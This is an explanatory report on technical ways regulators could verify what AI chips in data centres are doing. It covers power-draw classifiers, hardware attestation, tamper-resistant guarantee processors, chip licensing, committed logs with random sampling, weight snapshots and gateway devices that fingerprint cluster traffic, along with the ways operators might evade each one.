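A large data centre has too many chips for a coil on each one to be practical. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs and a power supply of 150 megawatts. Its electricity passes through 60 main switchboards and eventually reaches the racks through panels that can each carry up to 197.5 kilowatts. The site therefore needs at least 760 panels, each supplying about a hundred chips. A verifier could meter the panels or the switchboards, but each reading would combine the power used by many chips, and Kimpson didn't test a coil on more than one chip.

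Combined readings can still be informative because the chips in a training run work in step. Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured this on real clusters while designing POLCA, a Microsoft system for fitting more servers onto the same power supply (*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, 2024).

| Reading from production clusters | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
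| Largest rise within two seconds, as a share of power capacity | 37.5% | 9% |
| Peak use, as a share of power capacity | 97% | 79% |
| Usual pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

During inference, individual chips also draw bursts of power when they read prompts. But users send prompts at different times, so the bursts largely average out across a cluster. In training, the chips pause together to exchange results.

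This is good evidence that the difference remains visible in a real fleet, but nobody in those clusters was trying to hide anything, and Patel and colleagues didn't build a classifier. The swings also varied in size. In three models trained on a single server, power fell at the end of each cycle to about 75%, 50% and 20% of the chips' rated maximum.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* proposes a way to find this rhythm in the power supply of a whole building. Software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at different frequencies around one cycle per second. It then looks for a frequency that stands out from frame to frame. The software allows this frequency to drift, because a slow or overheating chip can delay a training run, but subtracts points for each jump. If the score is high enough, the software classifies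 the workload as training.

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. A simpler method designed for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Microsoft's readings for a row of racks came every two seconds, and at that rate the simulated detector did no better than chance, so a verifier would probably have to install faster meters.

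A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three a day at an honest data centre. The researchers reduced this by combining the evidence from successive periods. Under the most effective disguise they tried, the detector missed training in up to 73% of individual periods, but the combined evidence revealed 87% of the runs within a day. Only about one honest data centre in a thousand would set off a false alarm in that time. Nearly all of the other runs would have stayed hidden however long the verifier watched. In a small training test, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

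The main weakness is that all the power readings were simulated. The training readings come from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based the model on published measurements but couldn't test it closely against real facilities, because operators keep those data private. The study uses its own simulation of inference, which hasn't been compared with real readings. Real inference may be more regular. For example, a company that runs a model over a huge batch of documents might use power in a rhythm much like that of training.

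Data centres may also remove the rhythm for honest reasons, because large swings in demand can destabilise the electricity grid. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a training job on 50,000 GPUs that might use 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. It proposes giving each rack a power supply with energy storage that spreads each change over tens of seconds. A meter at the building's entrance would then show almost no rhythm. The verifier could move its meter to the chips' side of the power supply, or measure the power going in and out of storage, which has to follow the same rhythm. Either option could require thousands of meters, because every rack would have its own storage.

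The electricity company's records are easier to get but show less. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts, as do many facilities unrelated to AI. More frequent readings from the grid might help link the parts of a training run split across sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when one job runs at several sites, power use at every site follows the same cycle.

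In an ordinary cloud, the verifier would also have to deal with many tenants sharing the same power supply. In the simulations, the detector could still find a training run that made up only a fifth of the AI load. But the rhythm doesn't show whose run it is or how large it is, and the verifier needs to know both if the rules allow tenants to train small models.

Comparing power use with declared work would be harder still, because the operator would have to declare every tenant's workload and the verifier would have to record each one. In a rough test, Kimpson found that a short reference recorded on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days. Frequent software changes would probably add to the work, because tenants who update their programs every week might need new recordings just as often. Each recording session would also give a dishonest operator another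 chance to contaminate the reference. The method is much better suited to a cluster where one company runs the same finished model for months.

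## What can hardware attestation prove about a workload?

With hardware attestation, a processor or AI chip produces a signed statement of what software the machine has loaded, and anyone with the right public key can check the signature. This is far more exact than inferring the software from the current in a power cable, but it covers less than a regulator would usually like to know.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

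Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. For attestation, the private key must be stored where the machine's owner can't read it. The attestation procedure has five steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses the key into each GPU at the factory, where no software, firmware or host system can read it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, which shows that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
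2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and adds the hash to a protected register.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the register's value and the random number into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

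Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it. Each addition follows the same rule:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

The final value therefore depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. Changing one byte of the program that starts the operating system changes every later value, and a program that loads late can't remove the trace of an earlier one.

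The random number in each report stops the machine's owner from resending one good report for months. It shows that the report is new, but the software may have started long before. NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so a regulator who wants to know about day 20 of a 28-day rental has to request another report that day.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware, the manufacturer's attestation service and the list of approved values. If the list is out of date, the verifier might accept software with a known flaw.

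### Checking an approved program

Suppose a company rents a server with eight AI chips and uses it to answer questions from a hospital's patients. A regulator allows this only if the server runs an approved inference program. The company doesn't want to reveal its model's weights, and it must keep the patients' questions private.

1. The company and the regulator agree on a disk image that contains an operating system, the inference program and nothing else. The program takes in a question and returns an answer. It has no training code, and nobody can log in to the machine. The regulator reads the code and calculates the image's hash, which begins, say, 7f3a.
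2. The company starts the image in a confidential VM, whose memory the operator can't read. The processor hashes the image as it loads.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys. The private key stays in the VM's protected memory, and the public key goes into the report.
4. The regulator sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the image's hash, the program's public key and the random number. The eight GPUs sign reports about their own firmware.
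5. The regulator checks all of these. If everything matches, it knows that the approved program is on the machine and holds the new private key.
6. The program hashes the model's weights and signs the result. The regulator compares this with the hash of a model that has already passed its safety tests.

The regulator now has hashes, firmware versions and chip identities, but no questions, answers or weights. If the company had added a training routine to the program, the image would have had a different hash and the check would have failed.

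| Claim | Does the check establish it? |
|---|---|
| The processor and GPUs are genuine | Yes, unless somebody has extracted a key |
| The machine started with the approved image | Yes |
| The report is new | Yes, because it contains the regulator's random number |
| The model is the one the regulator tested | Yes, because the approved program hashes the weights it loads |
| Nobody has taken over the program since it started | No |
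| The questions come from the hospital's patients | No |
| The company isn't training a model on other machines | No |

An attacker can exploit a bug in the program after startup without changing the hashes. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger check, called proof of execution. The hardware monitors one run of a program, stops it if anyone interferes, and signs the output only if the run finishes after the verifier's request. The signature would show that a particular program produced a particular output. However, the paper is about small devices, not GPU servers.

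The company also chooses which machines to show the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests chips that can start only with software that certifies every job, so that their owner couldn't leave one out. The paper outlines how this might work, but no complete version exists. The regulator would also need to know about all of the company's chips.

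### One hash, many uses

The hospital example works because the inference program does only one thing. AI companies more often use general-purpose software. If an image contains Linux, Python and PyTorch, attestation would confirm only that this software is on the machine, because the hash is the same whether the customer uses it to run a chatbot, simulate the weather or fine-tune a model on malicious software.

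One remedy is to lock the image so that nobody can add anything later. For customers who want to keep their own staff away from sensitive data, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing every way of logging in, making storage read-only, blocking network access with a firewall and accepting only authorised, logged requests. A regulator would want the same steps because a company that can't log in to its own machine can't start a training run on it.

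Another approach is to keep recording what the machine loads after startup. *Part II* of a three-part study of AI hardware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, on credible records of how a model was trained. The machine creates a temporary key when it starts and uses it to sign a record of the code and data it loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the code and data can check them against the record. This is much more informative than a hash of PyTorch, but it exposes trade secrets in the code and data to the auditor, unless a program inside the protected machine can do the checking.

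Frequent updates make verification harder, because somebody has to approve a new hash for each version. AWS lets a verifier instead accept any image signed with a particular certificate. This is convenient for a customer protecting its own data, but a regulator would have to control the signing key. Otherwise the customer could sign a training program and still pass the check.

Even with a perfectly locked image, attestation identifies only the program and perhaps the model, not the user's purpose.

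### How secrecy can help with proof

Memory encryption hides a workload from the operator, but the same hardware can still support oversight because it prevents the operator and other outsiders from changing the workload unnoticed. A signed result from inside the workload is therefore believable, and a customer can use it to prove one fact while keeping the rest secret, as Heim and colleagues had hoped.

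*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a design for running safety tests on AI models. A protected machine loads the test program, the test questions and the model's weights, runs the tests, and publishes the results with hashes of all three inputs. A regulator learns how that specific model did on that specific test without getting a copy of the weights. The developer doesn't have to see the questions, which makes it harder to prepare the model for them.

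The developer might worry that a secret test will leak the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a pass or a fail. That is one bit, whereas a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits. They also report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy software.

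Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, and they don't depend on trusting a chip. But *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) says they require too much computation for this sort of use and treats protected hardware as the less demanding alternative.

All these methods need the customer's cooperation. A customer with something to hide will not offer a proof, so a law or the operator's contract would have to make attestation a condition of renting the chips.

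### What customers can buy in 2026

AWS added attestation for its ordinary virtual machines in September 2025. Until then, according to AWS (2025), customers could lock their own administrators out of a machine but could not verify that a given machine was set up this way.

The customer builds an "attestable" image with AWS's version of Linux, and a tool calculates the expected hashes. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the system hashes the boot program when the machine starts. That program contains further hashes and loads only what matches them, so the boot program's hash alone can cover all the code the machine will run. AWS's key-management service can also act as the verifier. It releases a decryption key only to a machine whose report matches the expected hashes, so an altered machine can start but can't read the customer's data.

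Google Cloud offers an attestation service alongside its confidential VMs. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* describes a confidential VM that also protects an attached GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential VM together with its NVIDIA GPUs, so the customer gets one result for the whole machine.

NVIDIA's own service compares a chip's report with published values for its firmware and drivers, and returns a signed pass or fail. A second service tracks certificates that NVIDIA has withdrawn. Commercial use requires a paid licence. The 2026 terms also allow NVIDIA to collect network addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so it may learn which of its chips are using the service.

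| Service | What signs the report | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS instance attestation | AWS's hypervisor | The boot program, its settings and, through them, the image |
| Confidential VM | The Intel or AMD processor | The software the VM started with |
| NVIDIA GPU attestation | The GPU | The chip's identity, firmware and related software |

A regulator can use AWS's report to check one of AWS's tenants, but the report shows almost nothing about AWS itself, because AWS writes the hypervisor that signs it. The report also gives constant values for the earliest boot code, which AWS controls and wants to be able to update. In a confidential VM, by contrast, the signature comes from a key that the operator doesn't have.

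NVIDIA describes its GPU attestation report as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The report contains nothing about the workload, and a GPU that meets both conditions can train any model. To learn about the program, a regulator also needs the CPU's report.

With the protection on, NVIDIA measured 1.0% to 7.5% less output per GPU on a Blackwell server running a large Qwen model. These are the seller's own figures for inference with one model, but they suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the feature off.

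Scale is a bigger problem. NVIDIA's system covers up to eight connected GPUs. A training run on 32,000 chips would involve 4,000 such groups, each with its own report, and those reports wouldn't show that all the groups were training the same model.

People who use a model through a company's website or API mostly can't get attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's nor AWS's main model service offered it to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document any confidential inference. The paper estimates that companies could offer attestation within two or three years if a regulator required them to, because the hardware is already in commercial use.

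### A guard on the data path

Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that would do much more than report what software has loaded. Their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, add a small, separate "guarantee processor" to an AI chip to monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. They also add an enclosure that protects both the chip and this processor from tampering.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the added hardware to reach the AI chip. Monitoring this traffic is useful because a single chip in a training run, viewed alone, appears only to be multiplying matrices. The data it exchanges with other chips shows which chips are working together, and so how much computing is going into one model.

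The added hardware would also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and control which other chips get the key. A chip without the key couldn't join the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing the encryption would take on an H100, which can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips. At about 75 operations per byte, encryption would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or roughly 3% of the chip's computing capacity. Dedicated circuits might reduce this.

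The guarantee processor could check a workload in several ways. For example, a developer might declare each calculation in advance, and the processor would compare the declaration with what it observes. Or the developer might have to use an approved set of commands that can't express a forbidden workload. The processor would then sign a certificate that the workload met the rule, without revealing the model.

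Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. As of April 2025, they mentioned one prototype, which measures power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists the full design among methods that require research, but it classes simpler checks based on existing commercial attestation as an engineering problem.

### Four mechanisms compared

FlexHEGs are one design among many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares four things governments might want AI hardware to do. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

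| Mechanism | What the hardware would do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Sign measurements of how much computing a job used, or proof of which data or tests it included | Combining evidence from thousands of chips |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show which chips have fast connections to each other, or limit their number | A few compromised chips could link clusters that should be separate |
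| Location verification | Give evidence of roughly where a chip is | Internet delays are an imprecise measure of distance |
| Offline licensing | Run at full speed only until a licensed amount of computing is used up | Somebody has to control the licences |

The first two would be weakened most if developers learn to train large models over slow connections, because it would be hard to tell which chips belong to the same run. Licensing would be affected less, since each chip needs its own licence wherever it is.

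A licence here is a signed digital message that permits one named chip to do a set amount of work, with a serial number to prevent reuse. The circuits can be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that spreads 10,000 security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

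Licensing and signed measurements both need a trustworthy meter. Signing a number doesn't help if the number is already wrong. AI chips count their operations, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can reset the counters, because they were designed for finding faults. They suggest meters that users can't reset and that keep their values when the power is off.

### Protecting the telemetry

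The classifier that recognised training from nine readings a second needs genuine numbers too. Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that a real system would need:

1. A tamper-resistant way to read the counters. The monitoring program has to get its numbers from protected firmware or hardware, not from a driver that the suspect controls.
2. An authenticated channel to the verifier. The hardware signs the readings and includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can replace them on the way or replay last month's readings from an innocent chatbot.
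3. Secure boot for the monitoring software, meaning that the machine refuses to start an altered version. This has to cover the classifier itself, or somebody could swap it for one that labels everything "inference".

Companies already sell things close to the second and third. The first probably needs the chipmaker's help, because today's readings normally reach the operator through software on the server.

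With all three in place, the readings would be genuine, but a tenant could still disguise the training itself.

### Whose word is it?

With attestation, a verifier trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator's software. NVIDIA certifies its chips' keys, publishes the approved firmware values and runs the service that compares them. If it certified a dishonest version of its firmware, perhaps because a government ordered it to, every check would still pass. An American regulator examining an American company can probably accept that risk, but a Chinese regulator verifying an agreement with the United States probably couldn't.

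Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the trusted part small. A simple guarantee processor could have a public design, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen units to see whether they match it. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same check and take a majority vote. This is reasonable for a small new component, but it doesn't help people who have to rely on NVIDIA's existing chips.

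Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent. A company designing its fastest chips must also weigh security against speed and release dates, so Baker and colleagues see advantages in separate monitoring devices.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have already defeated some current protections. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA didn't claim in 2025 that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and it concedes in its 2026 terms that "no technology is absolutely secure". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, says a verifier therefore has to judge the machine's surroundings separately. It mentions newer work that ties an attestation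 report to a registered machine in a secured data centre.

In an ordinary cloud, the tenant never touches the machine, so an operator can use attestation to check a tenant without worrying much about physical attacks. If a regulator suspects the operator, or a developer that owns its data centre, the suspect controls the building and the machines and has plenty of time to attack them. Petrie and Aarne think existing protections may still be enough within one country, where a large effort to break them would be hard to hide. They don't think these protections are enough against sophisticated opponents with unrestricted physical access, and they believe a determined state could probably break even the best enclosures now on sale.

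A breakable enclosure can still be useful if it shows signs of tampering, because inspectors who open a random sample of servers have a good chance of noticing an attack on thousands of chips. This would be enough for checking what the chips have already done. Guaranteeing how they will be used in the future is harder, because the enclosure would have to disable the chip before somebody could remove the safeguards.

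### Old chips and new costs

Any new hardware feature leaves out the chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that those chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add flexHEGs to their designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts.

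Replacing chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each. The alternative is to add the guard to existing servers, and Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best place for it. The card already carries the traffic between servers, and some operators already fit their own cards. A guard there would miss the faster exchanges between chips inside one server, unless it could also read the chips' memory. It would also be easier to separate from the AI chip than a guard built into the chip.

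Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in normal conditions, 5% if a regulation requires it, and 20% with strong political support, but these figures are mostly guesswork. They give no full estimate of what a flexHEG would cost. The enclosure is particularly difficult because a current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and every opening for air or coolant is a possible way in.

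False alarms could cost more than the sensor hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a very low false-alarm rate per chip becomes a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips. If a sensor wrongly disabled one chip in a large training run, the others might have to stop and wait.

### Who could switch the chips off?

In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave government agencies a way to listen in. Critics objected to the surveillance and found weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used. O'Gara and colleagues expect people to be just as suspicious of AI chips that report to a government.

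Attestation alone doesn't give anyone control over a chip. The regulator in the hospital example can read a report but can't stop the server. With licensing, whoever issues the licences can stop a data centre by withholding them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives this as the main objection to remote disablement, since many countries wouldn't accept chips that another government could turn off. A criminal who stole the licensing key would have the same power.

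One answer is to require several governments to approve a shutdown. Another is to give up the power to order one. Baker and colleagues describe a version of licensing in which the chips' owner approves its own licences on a few known machines and the verifier only watches those machines. The verifier would detect undeclared use but couldn't block anything. O'Gara and colleagues would limit monitoring to the largest AI systems, publish the design of the monitoring hardware, and share data only with the owner's knowledge and consent.

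A device that only reports seems better for a regulator that mainly wants to check declarations, because it lacks the power people fear most, which is switching chips off. But Petrie and Aarne also want flexHEGs to accept new rules as AI changes, and an update could add that power. Before installing one, a data centre's owner would want to know who has to approve an update, and whether an update can change the list of approvers.

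## What kinds of log could an outsider check?

Suppose a regulator suspects an operator of hiding a training run, and the operator hands over a log of everything its chips did in the past year. The operator has had a year to edit that log. It could have deleted the run, relabeled it as inference, or written the whole file the night before. The file's date can't rule this out, because whoever controls a computer can set its clock.

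A secure processor might keep the log instead of the operator. Other methods leave the log with the operator but make it much harder to falsify.

### Fixing a record in advance

Every night, the operator calculates the hash of that day's log and sends it to the regulator. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, however long the log is, and nobody can work back from it to the contents. If the regulator asks in November for the log of 3 March, the operator has to produce a file that matches the hash it sent in March. It is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash, so the operator can produce the original or refuse, but it can't pass off an edited version as the original.

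If each day's log includes the previous day's hash, changing any earlier log would change the latest hash. The operator can also arrange the hashes so that it can reveal one record and keep the others secret. It hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, which it sends to the regulator. For the customer with 64 chips for 28 days, a log with one record per chip per hour has 43,008 records. To prove that one of them was in the log, the operator needs to show only that record and 16 hashes.

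A hash doesn't hide a record that is easy to guess. If a record can contain only the word "training" or the word "inference", the regulator can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the operator sent the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, an operator could log a training run as "inference" on the day it happens and send the hash of that false record. The regulator therefore has to check at least some records against other evidence.

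### How many records to check

Checking all 43,008 records would be a lot of work, but a small random sample can be enough. If 5% of the records are false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all true is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An outsider who checks 60 random records therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
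|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the log, so sixty checks would work just as well on 43 million records.

The regulator has to choose the records at random, after the operator has committed to them. Otherwise the operator could make sure that the records to be checked were true. Each check also has to be able to recognise a false record. If it does so only half the time, 60 checks of a log with 5% false records have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can't detect activity that the operator never recorded.

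### Fingerprints of the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to get records from the chips themselves, to show whether a company has carried out a large training run that breaks agreed rules.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The copy goes into the owner's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of it where the owner can't change it.
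2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. The verifier picks some of the company's chips at random and inspects them. It compares their serial numbers with its list, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the training record that led to those weights.
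5. The verifier checks that the training record is genuine by rerunning parts of it, and then checks whether the training followed the rules.

The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the time in advance could load harmless weights just before it. The saved copies let the verifier check the training without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. The verifier can start from one copy, repeat the training up to the next, and compare its result with that saved copy.

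Each chip holds millions or billions of a model's weights, and training again with the same data and settings produces nearly the same numbers. Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false training record that would produce those weights, but leaves this to further research. Developers wouldn't have to show the verifier their data or weights, because the two sides would run the check together under cryptographic protection.

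Sampling makes the inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and performs 10^26 forbidden operations in 30 days. This takes at least about 38,600 chips running at full speed, or 39% of the total. If the firmware saves weights every ten days on average, each of those chips has a 95% chance of saving them at least once in the 30 days. A randomly chosen chip from the company's stock therefore has about a 37% chance of holding evidence, and a random sample of six has about a 94% chance of including at least one that does.

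Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier would have to inspect each year for a 90% chance of catching a run that takes 30 days:

| Size of the run, in operations | Company with 100,000 chips | World with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures assume chips as fast as an H100. With chips three times as fast, finding a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

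Weights saved before a run passes the legal threshold aren't evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, but the verifier can allow for this by basing its inspections on half the legal threshold.

A more serious problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether it should be saving weights. Until somebody finds one, companies would need to exempt some of their chips, and the scheme could not guarantee anything about those chips. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested in 2026 might help to check whether exempted chips are really doing other work. The firmware also needs the location of a program's weights in memory, which varies between programs.

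### Accounting for every chip-hour

The verifier can't take a fair sample of a company's chips without a complete list of them. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few factories make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up the verified uses of those chips, which also requires a record of how the chips were used over time.

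A register of chip-hours could have one line for each chip and hour. The verifier knows how many chips and hours there were, so a missing line is easy to notice. Suppose 30,000 of the 64-chip customer's 43,008 lines belong to a chatbot and 12,000 to a fine-tuning job, and the verifier has checked samples of both. The other 1,008 lines are unexplained. A chip capable of 10^15 operations per second can perform 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so the unexplained chip-hours could account for at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so the verifier can ignore those lines.

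On a large cluster, the same share of unexplained time matters much more. A cluster of 32,000 such chips has about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. If 1% of those hours are unexplained, that time could hide 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. If a job needs six hours and the operator enters ten in the register, four hours are free for something else. To catch this, the verifier has to know how fast the job should run on those chips, which it could find out by rerunning part of the job.

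### Six layers of verification

No single record covers everything, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining several independent kinds of evidence. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle detect violations on its own if governments developed it fully:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Have the chips log traces of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
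| Network recorders | Copy the data that chips send each other, to compare with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measure, for example, power use, to check that declared work adds up to the total | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
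| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the results |

A verifier needs both network recorders and reruns. A recorder can show that a particular stream of numbers passed between two chips at 3 o'clock, but the numbers mean little by themselves. The operator then declares which program and data produced them. The verifier reruns a randomly chosen part of that program on a small cluster that both sides have physically secured, and compares the output with the recording. The rerun saves the verifier from taking the operator's word for what the recording contains, and the recording prevents the operator from inventing a harmless program afterwards.

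Baker and colleagues think that countries could eventually have confidence in such a system, and they found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified. But they expect that violators could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Somebody still has to design or choose the recorders and sensors, build the trusted clusters, and develop tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. Researchers also need a way to prove from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, and tests to detect code written to deceive a partial rerun. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

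### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A large cluster has many connections between its chips but relatively few to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording only the outside connections. Their design is for a data centre that runs language models for customers over the internet. They assume that a secret workload is of little use if its results can't leave the building.

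Their "Secure Gateway Device" sits just inside the data centre, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming messages and before the network that leads to the chips. All traffic has to pass through it in both directions. The device does three things:

- It overwrites the parts of each message's address information that the sender can choose freely, since somebody could use them to carry a hidden code.
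- It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a code either.
- It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

The operator has to keep the data behind each hash. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the model on the same questions and checks that it gives the same answers. If enough of these checks succeed, the verifier can conclude that the declared work left the chips little capacity for anything else.

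Each side might suspect the other of having rigged the device. The operator could fear that it leaks customers' conversations, and the verifier could fear that it lets secret data through. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, simple components that copy the light in one fibre into a second. The operator can check that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can watch the device's output in the same way. The device also needs random numbers. To generate them, each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

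The delay would be about 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a chatbot's users would hardly notice. Storage is a larger burden. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, excluding the servers to run them and any spare copies. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes.

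These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token travels in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging, and gets its own hash. Hashing each token separately would also be bad for privacy, because a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, and the verifier could hash them all in advance and read the conversations. Hashing 100 messages together would prevent this and reduce the verifier's storage to about 2 petabytes. But the more messages a hash covers, the more work the verifier has to rerun to check it, and checking a single hash for a month would mean rerunning the whole month's work.

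The device has several blind spots:

- It doesn't detect secret work that stays inside the data centre, or whose result is short enough to send out a few bits at a time.
- It places no limit on information hidden in the questions that come in.
- An operator can pretend that some answers broke off because of a hardware fault, and choose where they break off. This could carry about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.
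- It can't detect a radio transmitter, signals sent through the power supply, or any other route out of the building. Somebody else has to guard against those.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but haven't built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that stock exchanges already use hardware that records traffic at such speeds, and that other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden codes from it. The speed problem therefore looks solvable, though the reruns are harder.

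### Reruns that don't match

AI chips often give slightly different answers when they run the same program twice on the same input. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. If a computer using standard 64-bit floating-point numbers adds 1 to 10^16 and then subtracts 10^16, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 1. If it subtracts 10^16 before adding the 1, it gets 1. An AI chip divides long sums among many cores, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software version and how many users' questions the chip is processing together.

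In a chatbot, a tiny difference can occasionally change which word the model produces, and this changes the rest of the answer. In training, a difference in one update carries over into the next. In 2023, Shavit expected that verifiers would be unable to reproduce training runs perfectly.

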